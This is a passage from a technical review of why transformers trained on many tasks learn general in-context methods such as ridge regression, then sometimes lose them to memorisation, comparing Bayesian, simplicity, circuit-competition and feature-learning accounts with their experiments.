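Training doesn't help either, if it works as intended. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) splits the average squared error of any in-context predictor into two parts:

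error = average (prediction − Bayesian prediction)² + average remaining uncertainty about the answer

Training can reduce the loss only by bringing the model's predictions closer to the Bayesian prediction. For a finite pool of training tasks, the Bayesian prediction is the same as the memorising predictor's. Raventós and colleagues concluded that Bayesian inference on the training distribution cannot fully explain in-context learning.

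That conclusion is narrower than the word "non-Bayesian" in the paper's title may suggest. Ridge regression is Bayesian inference with a Gaussian prior over all tasks. The objection therefore rules out only one prior, the list of training tasks. A defender of the Bayesian account still has to explain why a network trained on that list would behave as if it had a different prior.

### A prior over methods

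The most developed reply comes from Daniel Wurgaft, Ekdeep Singh Lubana and colleagues in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, which applies Bayesian reasoning at two levels. Within a prompt, a predictor assigns probabilities to tasks, and during training, the network assigns probabilities to two predictors, the memorising predictor M and the generalising predictor G. Even if an unseen task has zero probability under M, the network can still give a substantial probability to G, which handles the task well.

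The approach comes from rational analysis, a tradition in cognitive science that explains behaviour as the best response to an environment under limited resources. The network's output is modelled as a weighted average:

prediction = p · M(prompt) + (1 − p) · G(prompt), where p = 1/(1 + e^(−η))

The number η is the logarithm of the odds in favour of memorising. At η = 0 the two predictors have equal weight, and at η = 3 the memorising predictor has 95% of it. For N training steps and D training tasks,

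η = γ · N^(1−α) · ΔL − log 2 · (K_M^β − K_G^β)

The ΔL term represents evidence from the training data. ΔL is the average loss of G on the training tasks minus that of M, so it is positive when memorising fits better. For an ideal Bayesian learner, the evidence would grow in proportion to N. But a network's loss usually falls as a power of the amount of training, so Wurgaft and colleagues assume that networks learn less efficiently and replace N with N^(1−α). If α were 0.5, for example, four times as much training would give only twice as much evidence.

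The K terms represent a preference for simplicity. K is the length of the shortest program that implements the predictor, and each predictor starts with a probability proportional to 2^(−K^β). Nobody can compute the shortest program exactly, so the researchers estimated K by compressing each predictor's code and stored data with four standard programs and taking the size of the smallest file. K_M grows with the pool because the memorising predictor has to include its table of tasks, while K_G stays the same.

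Early in training there is little evidence and the simpler G has the advantage. Later the evidence for M accumulates and can overcome its extra complexity, which would explain transience, the rise and later loss of the ability to solve unseen tasks. Setting η to zero gives the time of the switch:

N* = [ log 2 · (K_M^β − K_G^β) / (γ · ΔL) ]^(1/(1−α))

A larger pool of training tasks delays the switch because it lengthens the table, which raises the numerator, and makes the two predictors more alike on those tasks, which lowers ΔL. The delay therefore grows faster than the number of tasks.

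### How well the formula fits

Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula in three settings. In the simplest, each task is an urn with its own mix of coloured balls, and the network predicts the next ball from those drawn so far. The memorising predictor compares the draws with the urns from training. The generalising predictor adds one to the number of times each colour has been drawn and converts the totals into probabilities.

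The linear-regression setting resembles that of Raventós and colleagues. In the classification setting, the prompt lists noisy items with their labels and ends with another noisy copy of one of them, which the network must label. The memorising predictor looks up this last item among those from training and ignores the labelled examples in the prompt. The generalising predictor copies the label of the most similar items in the prompt.

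For each configuration, they trained 11 transformers on pools of 4 to 4,096 tasks and saved them at many points during training. The results gave a map of behaviour across pool size and training time. They made 72 maps, varying the length of the prompt, the dimension of the tasks and the width of the feed-forward layers. The formula has three adjustable numbers per map (α, β and γ), which they fitted on 80% of the conditions, and they kept the rest for checking. An earlier method that fitted a separate weight for every condition would have needed more than 900 numbers for many of the maps.

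The formula closely matched the transformers' predictions. In linear regression, it accounted for an average of 97% of the variance. Mean agreement was 0.92 in classification, and the mean rank correlation was 0.97 for the urns. Without α, the formula had memorisation setting in much too fast, and without β, it penalised complexity too severely. Wider networks memorised more, and the fitted β fell as width increased.

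Away from the boundary, the networks behaved much like one predictor or the other, so to reach these figures the formula mainly had to predict where the boundary lies and how abrupt it is. The figures also describe predictions on the training tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues separately measured performance on unseen tasks, which rose and then fell as expected, but they left fitting the formula to those results for future work.

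They also disagree with Raventós and colleagues about what happens when the number of tasks exceeds the threshold. In eight-dimensional regression with 256 and 512 tasks, their transformers kept getting closer to the generalising predictor throughout training, but they approached the memorising predictor faster. The first trend therefore does not necessarily show a lasting preference for generalising. Both distances can shrink together because a partly trained network also makes errors that neither predictor makes. On this reading, the threshold is only the number of tasks at which memorisation becomes too slow to notice.

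The evidence for that reading is incomplete. To observe late switches in the urn setting, Wurgaft and colleagues trained models on 256 urns for two million steps and on 512 urns for ten million. The last two switches they observed departed from the predicted times because the move towards memorisation slowed more than the formula predicts. With a constant learning rate, some models also seemed to stop part-way. Gradually lowering the rate could bring them closer to the predicted path, but in one regression experiment this worked with 500 warm-up steps and failed with 5,000. Under the formula, the switch can also take almost forever once the two predictors give nearly the same answers. For very large pools, the two sides may therefore disagree about a switch that would take too much training to observe.

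### Whether the reply explains the general method

The reply answers the strict form of the zero-prior objection. A prior that favours short programs gives some probability to every program, including ridge regression, which is short. The prior therefore doesn't need to include the new task itself, as long as it gives some probability to a method that would solve it.

However, the formula doesn't explain how a network learns that method. Wurgaft and colleagues chose G as a candidate themselves, and they define it using the full distribution from which they sampled the training tasks, while the network is trained only on the sample. Given the two candidates, the formula predicts well which one the network will resemble, but it explains much less about why these are the candidates.

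The formula does not cover early training. When N is zero there is no evidence, so the formula gives most of the weight to the simpler predictor, which implies that an untrained network should already generalise almost perfectly. Since it doesn't, the researchers apply the formula only after the network's outputs have come close to some mixture of M and G. Before that, a network trained on regression, for instance, can start by always predicting the mean. This restriction excludes the period in which the general method first appears.

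Comparing all programs on simplicity and fit might fill the gap. A program that always answers zero is simpler than ridge regression but fits badly. Ridge regression with the wrong amount of shrinkage is about as simple as the correct version and fits slightly worse, because the pool is a sample from the Gaussian. So ridge regression with the right shrinkage could plausibly come out best among short programs without anyone choosing it as a candidate beforehand. Wurgaft and colleagues don't make this comparison, and its result would depend on how well program length reflects what is easy for a transformer.

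There is some reason to doubt that program length reflects difficulty for a transformer. In three of the classification conditions, the compressed code for the memorising and generalising predictors was about the same size, yet networks trained on few items clearly tended to memorise. The researchers restored the fit by multiplying the generalising predictor's code size by five. They acknowledge that this was a workaround, and they regard the link between program length and difficulty as a crucial limitation of their analysis.

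Other settings need other candidate predictors. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* uses four for Markov chains, because a predictor can either memorise or generalise, and can use either the overall frequency of each symbol or the transitions between symbols. With unlimited memory, memorising the transitions should fit the training data better than estimating them from the prompt. With many chains, a real network's limits could reverse that order. The general method would then be the best fit the network can achieve, with no need for an extra preference for simplicity. For models trained on tasks from a spherical cap, the distribution behind the training tasks covers only the cap, so neither M nor G as defined here could extend to tasks on the far side of the sphere.

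*When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general feature of Bayesian accounts, which cover inference once the relevant alternatives are available to the learner. By contrast, Turnbull and Simon derive an approximate version of the generalising predictor from the memorising one, without fitting a curve to training runs.

### Uncertainty about the weights

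The prior can also be over the network's weights. Some settings of the weights carry out the general method, so a prior that covers all settings gives that method some probability even if no training task resembles the new one. *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (Qchohi and Rossi, 2026) uses this kind of model to study grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but starts to generalise only much later, often abruptly.

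In these experiments, each task is to compute z, the remainder when ax + by is divided by a fixed number p. The pair (a, b) defines the task, and the transformer has to infer it from examples of x, y and z. The models were trained on 32 to 512 tasks. With 256 or more, they became accurate on unseen tasks if the inputs had appeared in training. When the inputs were also new, success was less consistent and depended on how many of the possible inputs the training data had included.

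Qchohi and Rossi estimated which weights were plausible given the training data, sampled several sets of them and compared the predictions. Their measure of epistemic uncertainty, meaning uncertainty due to lack of knowledge, is

entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the individual predictions

Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. If two sampled networks each put all their probability on a different answer, each has zero entropy and the average of their predictions has one bit, so the epistemic uncertainty is one bit. If both networks divide their probability equally between the same two answers, the epistemic uncertainty is zero.

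This uncertainty fell sharply around the time the models began to generalise, and it was much lower in models trained on 256 or 512 tasks than in those trained on fewer. Calculating it requires no correct answers, so it could help detect when a model begins to generalise if labelled tests are unavailable. The fall in uncertainty doesn't explain why training reaches the general method, because we would expect plausible networks to agree once they had all learned the same solution, however they reached it.

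Qchohi and Rossi support the timing with a calculation for ordinary Bayesian linear regression, where a prediction counts as correct if its error is below a set tolerance. In this calculation, uncertainty peaks when the excess error is still about nine times as large as when accuracy reaches 95%. Uncertainty also peaked before accuracy rose in the transformer, but they consider a proof for the full model not yet feasible.

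## The simplicity account

The Bayesian accounts leave open how training arrives at a general method. To explain this, Turnbull and Simon argued in November 2026 that the generalising predictor is approximately the simplest part of the memorising predictor, and that a model learns this part first on its way to memorising. On this view, a model that solves unseen tasks is underfitting, because it has not finished learning the predictor that minimises its training loss.

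### Learning one degree at a time

The argument starts from kernel regression, where the features are fixed and training only learns how to weight them. With unlimited training prompts, a kernel model would reproduce the memorising predictor exactly, because that predictor has the lowest average error on the pool. The model reproduces only part of that predictor when it has fewer prompts.

An existing theory of kernel regression predicts which part. It breaks a function into components called eigenfunctions, each with an eigenvalue that measures how readily the kernel fits it. Kernel regression needs few prompts to learn the components with large eigenvalues and many more for the rest. Turnbull and Simon studied kernels that depend only on the lengths of two prompts and the angle between them, as many standard kernels do. For these kernels, the components are approximately polynomials in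 the numbers that make up the prompt. The degree of a term is how many of these numbers it multiplies together. The eigenvalues fall steeply as the degree rises, so the model learns the memorising predictor roughly one degree at a time.

The memorising predictor is linear in the query, so every useful polynomial term contains exactly one entry of the query. Every useful term also has odd degree, because reversing the sign of every number in a prompt leaves the task unchanged and reverses the sign of the answer.

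At degree one, the model can only multiply the query by fixed coefficients. The best coefficients are m, the average of the training tasks, so the model predicts mᵀx_query and ignores the examples.

At degree three, it can also use the products yᵢxᵢ. If the inputs have variance one and the training tasks are equally spread in every direction, its estimate of the task becomes roughly

estimate = m + (Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ − L·m) / (L + d + 1)

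where L is the number of examples and d is the dimension. When m is zero, this is the result of one gradient step on the examples, which a single layer of linear attention can also compute. For long prompts, it approximates ridge regression. Apart from the mean, the formula contains nothing about the individual training tasks, so it works about as well for a new β as for a familiar one.

Terms of higher degree multiply several of the products yᵢxᵢ together, and their coefficients depend on finer statistics of the pool, called cumulants. The new terms at degree five depend on its third-order cumulants, which measure how lopsided the pool is. Those at degree seven depend on its fourth-order cumulants, which compare its tails with those of a Gaussian. A Gaussian's cumulants above second order are all zero, so these terms are absent from ridge regression. A finite sample from a Gaussian has some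 non-zero higher cumulants by chance, typically of a size proportional to 1/√T for T tasks. The terms that depend on them pull the estimate towards the training tasks.

### The two-slope example again

The earlier example with training slopes of −1 and +1 shows the idea in one dimension. In that case, the memorising formula simplifies to

memorising estimate = tanh(S/σ²), where S = Σᵢ xᵢyᵢ

The tanh curve rises steeply through zero and levels off at −1 and +1. Its simplest approximation is a straight line. For prompts with three examples, inputs of variance one and a noise variance of 0.25, the best-fitting line on the training tasks is 0.19·S.

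The prompt in the example has S = 3 and a true slope of 0.5. The line gives a slope of 0.57, and the full curve gives 1.00. For the new slope of 3, S is 18, and the line gives 3.4 while the curve still gives 1.00. The line overshoots both times because the inputs in this prompt are larger than average. Adding higher powers of S bends the line towards the curve, which improves predictions for the training slopes and worsens them for others. There is no S² term because the two training slopes differ only in sign, so the bending starts with S³, a term of degree seven once it includes the query.

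### How much of a task the degree-three term recovers

For short prompts, the degree-three estimate is a poor substitute for ridge regression. Without noise, Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ equals the matrix Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ times β. That matrix is L times the identity on average, but it varies randomly from prompt to prompt. Ridge regression corrects for the variation by inverting the matrix, plus its small extra term. A degree-three formula has to divide by a fixed number, and the best choice is L + d + 1. If the training tasks have a mean of zero, the estimate then recovers on average a fraction

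L / (L + d + 1)

of a new task. With 96 examples in three dimensions, this is 96/100, or 0.96. With 16 examples in eight dimensions, the main setting of Raventós and colleagues, it is 16/25, or 0.64. The remaining squared error, as a share of the error from always answering zero, is (d + 1)/(L + d + 1), which is 4% in the three-dimensional case and 36% in the eight-dimensional one. Ridge regression leaves less than 4% in eight dimensions, even with a noise variance of 0.25.

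Raventós and colleagues' transformers came close to ridge regression, so they must have learned more than the degree-three term. Turnbull and Simon point to a degree-five term that partly corrects for the varying matrix and does not depend on the individual training tasks. Adding it would raise the recovered fraction from 0.64 to about 0.85. A kernel model learns this term late, but Turnbull and Simon conjecture that networks that can learn features often learn it earlier, provided the pool is not too lopsided.

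Matching ridge regression exactly would require corrections of ever higher degree, so polynomial degree can only be a rough guide to what transformers learn first. Whether a term depends on the pool's higher-order statistics may matter more.

### Generalising with frozen features

Turnbull and Simon first tested kernel regression with 16 training tasks, five-dimensional inputs and seven examples per prompt. With up to about 50,000 training prompts, the measured errors closely followed the theory's predictions. The experiment could not reach memorisation, since the predicted curves extend to a trillion prompts. They also adjusted the inputs so that Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ was the same in every prompt. This makes the ridge regression estimate exactly proportional to Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, so the test avoids the difficulty with short prompts.

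The experiments that reached memorisation used random-feature models, which are two-layer networks whose first layer keeps its random starting weights while training adjusts the second. With eight training tasks, four-dimensional inputs and five examples per prompt, the model first relied on the mean task. After 100,000 to a million prompts, its error on new tasks fell below that of the memorising predictor. From about ten million prompts, the error rose again as the model learned the next terms. The model's features never changed, so transience doesn't require a network to build new internal circuits.

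The most striking result came from a random-feature model trained on only four tasks in three dimensions. The researchers chose tasks with a mean of exactly zero and equal variance in every direction, which places them at the corners of a regular tetrahedron. Four is the smallest number of tasks that can meet both conditions in three dimensions. With 96 examples per prompt, the model began to fit the degree-three term after about a million prompts and then predicted new tasks almost perfectly. It showed no sign of memorising the four tasks by the end of training, after roughly 800 million prompts. The theory still predicts eventual memorisation, because a tetrahedron is not symmetric about its centre. This was a single run, with a prompt length that suits the degree-three term.

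In a third experiment, they varied the number of randomly drawn tasks from 1 to 1,024, in eight dimensions with 15 examples per prompt. The error on new tasks matched the memorising predictor's for up to four tasks, then moved towards ridge regression's as the number rose to about 64. In this account, more tasks help because a larger random sample has statistics closer to a Gaussian's. However, the researchers stopped each run once its error was near the best that the degree-three term can achieve, and they estimate that learning the next terms would have taken at least 100 times as many prompts. The experiment therefore shows how the number of tasks affects the quality of the general solution, but it doesn't reproduce the threshold of Raventós and colleagues, which concerns what happens with further training.

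A standard kernel uses most of its data to fit polynomials that are irrelevant to the task, so for all these models the researchers designed a kernel that is linear in the query and omits many of the unneeded terms. They expect standard kernels to behave the same way with enough data. The experiments show that a model can generalise to new tasks without feature learning, but not that a standard kernel would do so with a practical amount of data.

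### Delaying memorisation in transformers

Turnbull and Simon then tested a prediction of the theory on 12-layer transformers, which can learn features. If memorisation depends on the higher-order statistics of the training tasks, removing those statistics should delay memorisation even with the same number of tasks.

The researchers trained each transformer on a pool of 256 tasks in eight dimensions, with 16 examples per prompt, for 300,000 steps. Every pool had a mean of exactly zero and equal variance in all directions. One type of pool consisted of ordinary Gaussian draws. The other two types contained the negative of every task, which removes all odd-order statistics. In one of these, they reduced the fourth-order statistics to 30% of their original size, and in the other they removed them almost entirely.

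All the transformers first approached ridge regression. Those trained on ordinary draws then began to memorise. Those trained on pools with reduced fourth-order statistics began later, and those trained on pools without these statistics kept generalising until training ended. Each pool has its own memorising predictor, and these predictors differ slightly in how well they do on new tasks, but too little to explain why memorisation began at different times.

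This experiment is the strongest evidence that the account applies beyond kernel models, because it changes the proposed cause while holding the number of tasks fixed. The comparison between the two symmetric types is the best controlled, since the ordinary pools also differ in their odd-order statistics. But adjusting the fourth-order statistics also suppressed the sixth-order ones, so the experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of the fourth order. It also doesn't establish whether the transformer learns the same polynomials as a kernel model, because the result would be similar if the transformer used another representation in which unusual features of the pool are hard to learn.

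### The discovery of transience

Researchers had tried to explain transience for several years before this. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023), the first detailed study, used images of handwritten characters. Each prompt contained eight labelled images and a ninth to classify, and three of the eight belonged to the same class as the ninth. Because each of the 1,600 classes kept the same label throughout training, a 12-layer transformer could either copy the label from the prompt or recall it from its weights. To test for copying, the researchers randomly assigned the labels 0 and 1 to two classes, so that recalling the training labels would not help.

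Earlier work with these settings had stopped after 500,000 training steps. Singh and colleagues continued for up to 50 million and found that the ability to copy peaked and then disappeared, while the training loss kept falling. Adding classes raised the peak and slowed the decline. Making the network wider also slowed the decline, but making it deeper had no consistent effect. When they trained separate networks on data that allowed only copying or only recall, width consistently helped recall but not copying. They concluded that the two strategies probably compete for space inside the network.

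Their regularisation experiments also pointed to competition. A penalty on large weights across the whole network could prevent the decline for as long as they trained. Penalising only the feed-forward layers or only the image encoder also reduced the decline, but penalising only the attention layers did not. Other research suggests that feed-forward layers store much of what a transformer memorises, so the penalty may have preserved copying by making recall harder to learn.

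### Competing circuits

*Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (Nguyen and Reddy, 2024) gives the most exact version of the competition idea. Its model has one attention layer followed by a feed-forward network. Each prompt contains 100 items labelled +1 or −1, then a copy of one of them without its label. The items and their labels come from a fixed list of K pairs. The model memorised the list when K was well below about 10,000 and learned to copy the label from the prompt when K was well above that.

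In their simplified model, the attention layer copies, the feed-forward network recalls, and the output adds their two scores. Each part learns from the error that remains, so whichever succeeds first slows the other down. The time needed to learn copying grows in proportion to the number N of items in the prompt, and the time needed to memorise the list grows roughly as K^0.7. Setting the two times equal gives

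threshold K* ∝ N^(1/0.7) ≈ N^1.43

so doubling the length of the prompt should raise the threshold about 2.7 times. The measured exponent was 1.41. The theory also explains why runs with the same settings can end differently. The time needed to learn copying depends exponentially on a random starting weight, and in about 250 runs near the threshold, the network usually learned to copy fairly early or not at all.

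In this model, the network loses its ability to learn from examples in the prompt only if training includes a penalty on the attention weights. Memorisation continues slowly after the network has learned to copy, and as the remaining error shrinks, the penalty gradually erases the copying circuit. Without the penalty, the circuit keeps getting stronger. This conflicts with the 2023 experiments, in which Singh and colleagues saw the ability disappear without any penalty. Nguyen and Reddy suggest that a penalty on the whole network affects its parts in ways that are hard to disentangle, but that can't explain why the ability disappears without one.

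Later work found that the circuits are not independent, at least in another small network. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer without feed-forward parts on 12,800 classes of characters in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*. After the network stopped copying the label of the matching image, it still depended on the prompt. It searched the prompt's labels for the one that training had paired with the query's class, and it chose that label even when the prompt attached it to a different image.

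The two strategies share the second layer, which copies a label from the prompt to the output. The switch happens in the first layer, where attention heads go from attending to the previous item to attending to their own position. When the researchers inserted the final second layer into earlier versions of the network, their behaviour barely changed, except at the very start of training. They argue that the slower strategy helps to build the second layer, which then lets the faster one emerge. Matching by image lasted when the prompt contained the exact image being classified instead of another image from the same class. It may therefore disappear in the standard task because two different drawings of a character are hard to match.

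*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* offers a more general explanation for linear regression. With pools of intermediate size, its two-layer transformers moved towards ridge regression before turning towards the memorising predictor. The paper proposes that this happens because the trade-off between accuracy and complexity shifts in favour of accuracy as training continues, and it supports this with estimates of the network's complexity. Turnbull and Simon group this work with the circuit explanations, but the trade-off doesn't depend on separate circuits and has more in common with the mixture weights of Wurgaft and colleagues.

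### Where the explanations disagree

The random-feature experiments show that transience doesn't always come from competition between learned circuits. Circuits may still matter in transformers, where Singh and colleagues traced the switch to particular attention heads in 2025. A transformer could use a circuit to implement a simple function that it later replaces with a more complex one.

The altered task pools provide a sharper test. Nguyen and Reddy's theory predicts the threshold from the number of items and the length of the prompt. It doesn't account for the statistics of the items, although it could if one assumed that some pools take longer to memorise. An account that measures complexity by the length of a task list seems to predict the wrong order of difficulty. Listing 128 tasks and adding their negatives takes about half as much space as listing 256 unrelated tasks, so the symmetric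 pools should be easier to memorise, yet the transformers memorised them later or not at all. The comparison isn't decisive, because memorisation may also reduce the loss by different amounts in different pools.

The split between runs favours the circuit account. Kernel theory predicts a smooth learning curve that depends little on the random starting weights, so it doesn't explain why two runs with the same number of tasks would end with opposite solutions. This also happened in the scrambled-image experiments of Kirsch and colleagues. Those experiments and Nguyen and Reddy's involved classification, where a network has to find the matching item before it can copy anything. This may produce a more abrupt change than regression does.

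The benefit of memorisation also differs between the tasks. In the character experiments, copying was enough to classify every training prompt correctly, so it isn't obvious why the model should use recall instead. In linear regression with a finite pool, the memorising predictor always has a lower loss, so the puzzle is why the general method comes first. This is the question the simplicity account addresses most directly.

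### A topic model with a predictable window

*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (October 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by counting parameters. Its task is another form of Wurgaft and colleagues' urn problem. Each of D topics (the urns) is a fixed set of probabilities for K tokens, and each document is T tokens drawn from one topic. The general method is again to add one to each token's count.

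Adding one is a linear rule, up to a scaling that makes the probabilities sum to one. A learner that has to discover it must estimate about K² numbers, however many topics there are. The specialised (memorising) predictor requires about DK numbers, the probabilities of every topic. Estimating p numbers from n tokens typically adds about p/(2n) to the loss. A learner benefits from the linear rule once this cost is smaller than G, the average improvement over guessing all tokens equally often. For N training documents, this gives two scales:

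in-context solution: N ≈ K² / (2TG)

specialised solution: N ≈ DK / T

With 32 tokens, 512 topics and documents of 128 tokens, G is about 0.23. The in-context solution should appear at roughly 17 documents and the specialised one at roughly 128. Doubling the number of topics delays the specialised solution to roughly 256 documents but doesn't change when the in-context solution appears, so the window between them widens. If the number of topics, D, is well below K/(2G), which is about 70 in this example, there is no window and the model specialises straight away.

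One-layer transformers followed both scales across different vocabularies, numbers of topics and document lengths, with no adjustable numbers in the formulas. Performance on unseen topics improved at the predicted point and worsened again at about DK/T documents. The paper concludes that transience is inevitable as the data grow, unless something limits the network's parameters or its training. But these experiments trained and tuned a separate network for each amount of training data, and the theory does not describe what happens during a single training run.

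The same kind of count doesn't explain the regression threshold. At 32,768 tasks, the transformers trained by Raventós and colleagues saw about two billion input-output pairs, or nearly 8,000 for every coefficient in the pool. This was more than enough data for them to specialise, yet further training moved them towards ridge regression. So a limit on how the network learns, rather than a shortage of data, probably delayed memorisation. The simplicity account can accommodate this, since the unusual features of a large pool are weak and learning one lowers the loss only slightly.

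### A model with exact training dynamics

*Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (Bai and Huang, 2026) follows the whole course of training in single-layer linear attention. The model's prediction is linear in its weights, so the training equations have an exact solution. Each independent combination of weights approaches its final value exponentially, at a speed that depends on how strongly the training prompts constrain it. As in kernel regression, the model learns some combinations long before others.

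In one experiment, the model was trained on a fixed set of prompts, each with its own task, ten-dimensional inputs and 100 examples. With 100 prompts, the error on new prompts fell steadily. With ten prompts, that error rose, although the training error dropped almost to zero. The model has 110 adjustable weights that affect the answer, so it can fit ten prompts without finding a general rule.

The ten-prompt result differs from transience, even though Bai and Huang also describe it as memorisation. Their model overfits individual prompts, including the particular inputs in them, whereas the memorising predictor, which linear attention can't express, works on any new prompt from a training task. With ten prompts, the model's test error got worse without first improving, so it had no general ability to lose. Because every prompt brings a new task, the experiment can't separate the effect of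 more tasks from that of more data. It shows that exact dynamics are possible for a small model, but provides little evidence for or against the simplicity account.

### Limits of the derivation

The simplicity account is best supported for linear regression with Gaussian inputs, but even there the derivation relies on approximations. Turnbull and Simon replace the kernel with a simpler one and assume that each degree has much less influence than the one before. They sketch a possible proof that their components are close to the true ones, and support it with numerical checks on four kernels. Their formula for the test error relies on a Gaussian approximation, which they found fails for one-dimensional inputs but works well in higher dimensions. The simplest formulas also assume long prompts and training tasks spread equally in all directions.

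The account has not yet explained the spherical-cap experiments. A low-degree polynomial can produce estimates that no average of the training tasks could match, so it might work on tasks from the far side of the sphere. But a cap is lopsided and unequally spread, and nobody has worked out what the account predicts for it at each degree. The degree-three term alone would not be enough, because with ten-dimensional inputs and 50 examples it leaves an error of about 0.18 on tasks of length one even under ideal conditions, and Goddard and colleagues required an error below 0.04.

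For nonlinear tasks, the general method need not be a low-degree part of the memorising method. Turnbull and Simon believe the same principle holds more widely, but they leave nonlinear tasks and natural language to future work.

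## The feature-learning account

Turnbull and Simon showed that a model can solve new linear-regression tasks using fixed features. But linear regression suits fixed features, because multiplying the raw numbers in the prompt already gives a rough answer. When the inputs are arbitrary symbols, or mix useful information with noise, a network may first have to learn a better way to represent them.

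According to the feature-learning account, training builds representations that suit a family of tasks, along with circuits that use them. A circuit is a group of connected parts that carries out a computation. The model needs no new circuits for a new task because the existing ones can process its examples.

Researchers can fairly easily find orderly structure inside a network that solves new tasks, but showing that the structure causes the transfer is harder, since it could be a by-product of training on many tasks. They can test this by ablation, which disables a component, or by patching, which copies a component's output from one prompt into the processing of another. They can also interfere with training so that a circuit forms late or not at all. Weaker methods only score how much each component seems to contribute, and *Artificial Unintelligence?* (2026) points out that such scores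 don't establish that a component is sufficient for the behaviour.

### Arithmetic with remainders

He, Doshi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to grok*, trained transformers on the kind of task that Qchohi and Rossi later used to study uncertainty:

z = ax + by mod 29

"Mod 29" means the remainder after division by 29. Since a and b can each take 29 values, there are 29² = 841 possible tasks (a, b). Each prompt has up to 32 examples, and the model predicts every z from the examples before it. The 29 numbers are separate tokens, so at the start of training nothing in the network reflects their order or size.

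The researchers varied the number of training tasks and the share of the 841 possible input pairs (x, y) that appeared in training. A six-layer transformer's behavior fell into four phases. With few tasks and few pairs, it solved only the training tasks, and only on pairs seen in training. With few tasks but more pairs, it also solved the training tasks on new pairs. With many tasks but few pairs, it solved new tasks, but only on pairs seen in training. With many of both, it solved new tasks on new pairs.

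Transfer to new tasks began at about 256 training tasks, or 30% of the total. Primes larger than 29 required more training tasks. As accuracy on new tasks rose, accuracy on the training tasks fell, most sharply in a two-layer model. He and colleagues interpret this as a change of method. The model can store every pair (a, b) and work out which one fits the prompt, until there are too many tasks to store. It then has to compute the answer from the examples, which it does equally well for old and new tasks.

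When trained on 256 tasks, the six-layer model learned the general method for solving new tasks but later lost it, so the researchers mapped the phases using the best point in each run. When trained on more tasks, the model kept the method until training ended.

### Two ways to answer without finding a and b

The models' answers fit two methods. The simpler one, which He and colleagues call Ratio Matching, uses an earlier example whose inputs are in the same ratio as the query's. Suppose the task is 2x + 5y, and the prompt contains x = 1, y = 2 and z = 12. The query x = 3, y = 6 is three times this example, so its result is 3 × 12 = 36, and the answer is 7, the remainder after dividing by 29. There are 30 possible ratios, so even with 31 random examples, this method could answer only about 65% of queries.

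The other method, Modular Regression, combines several examples. If the same prompt also contains x = 2, y = 1 and z = 9, then the query x = 4, y = 5 is twice the first example plus the second. The answer is 2 × 12 + 9 = 33, which is 4 modulo 29. Two examples with different ratios of x to y are enough to answer any query.

The two-layer model relied on Ratio Matching no matter how many examples it had. The four-layer model used Ratio Matching when it had very few examples, but with about ten it combined examples and solved new tasks almost perfectly. In long prompts, a single wrong answer made no difference to the four-layer model, and it still performed well when about 40% of the answers were wrong. Wrong answers hurt the two-layer model's performance much more.

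Neither method requires the model to work out a and b. A commentary on the forum LessWrong, *paper club he et al on modular arithmetic part i*, suggests that the models combine rules of thumb that hold for every task, instead of inferring the hidden task and then applying it. Its author acknowledges that this goes slightly beyond what the paper states, but the suggestion fits both methods.

### Circles of numbers

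Both methods involve multiplication, which becomes simple if the numbers lie on a circle in the right order. Every number from 1 to 28 is a power of 27, mod 29, so two numbers can be multiplied by adding their exponents and subtracting 28 if the sum is 28 or more. For example, 2 has exponent 15 and 3 has exponent 19. These add up to 34, and subtracting 28 leaves 6, which is the exponent of 6. If the numbers are placed round a circle in order of exponent, multiplying by a fixed number is a rotation.

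He and colleagues found this arrangement inside the models that solved new tasks. In the two-layer model, one of the first layer's attention heads attended only to the current token and the two before it. The researchers ran every pair (x, y) through the network and plotted the head's outputs along the two directions in which they varied most. The points formed small circles arranged around a larger one, and x determined each small circle's position. Points on the small circles and the larger one followed the order of the exponents. The pattern was the same for every task, so the model could use it unchanged on a new one.

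A second-layer head attended to earlier examples and formed circles that depended on the task. In the feed-forward layers, pairs with the same ratio y/x produced similar activity, which suggests that the network was dividing y by x. Activity in the last layer of the four-layer model changed with the length of the prompt. After two examples, it mostly reflected whether the query's ratio matched that of either example. After many examples, it was similar for queries with the same answer, as expected from Modular Regression. However, the researchers found no clear sign of how the feed-forward layers did the addition that this method requires.

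The circles were distorted in models trained on too few tasks to transfer to unseen ones. This is consistent with the circles causing the transfer, but those models also differed in everything else that depends on the number of training tasks. He and colleagues did not disable the heads containing the circles to see whether transfer disappeared. The two plotted directions also account for only about 40% of the variation in the first-layer head's output and 20% in the second-layer head's. The circles are a plausible mechanism for the transfer, but nobody has shown that they cause it.

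### Careful choice of tasks and batches

The transfer at 256 tasks also depended on an unusual training procedure. The researchers chose training tasks in groups of four that form a rectangle, such as (a, b), (a, b′), (a′, b) and (a′, b′). They reasoned that a task would be easier to learn if the model had already learned one of its two numbers. They also represented all training tasks equally in each batch and used the same inputs in the same order for every task.

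Without this batch design, they "could not make the model train". The loss usually stuck at about 3.0, compared with 3.4 for guessing evenly among 29 numbers. Even with the batch design, one four-layer model learned six of its 256 tasks almost immediately and the others only much later.

So the number of tasks is not enough to predict transfer. The models trained with ordinary batches couldn't solve the training tasks either, so their failure to transfer does not show which features transfer requires, and it does not support the feature-learning account.

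### Symbols with no fixed meaning

Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues later designed a task that made it impossible for a model to learn a fixed circle of numbers (*In-Context Algebra*, 2025). Their prompts list products of elements from small mathematical groups, such as the rotations and reflections of a polygon. They assign the elements to symbols at random for each prompt, so the same symbol can mean different things in different prompts.

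A four-layer transformer still achieved near-perfect accuracy on the three eight-element groups absent from training. It was less accurate on structures that lack some of the properties of groups, and it failed on structures whose products follow no general rules. So this kind of arithmetic does not require circles of numbers, but the model did rely on regularities that the new groups shared with the training groups.

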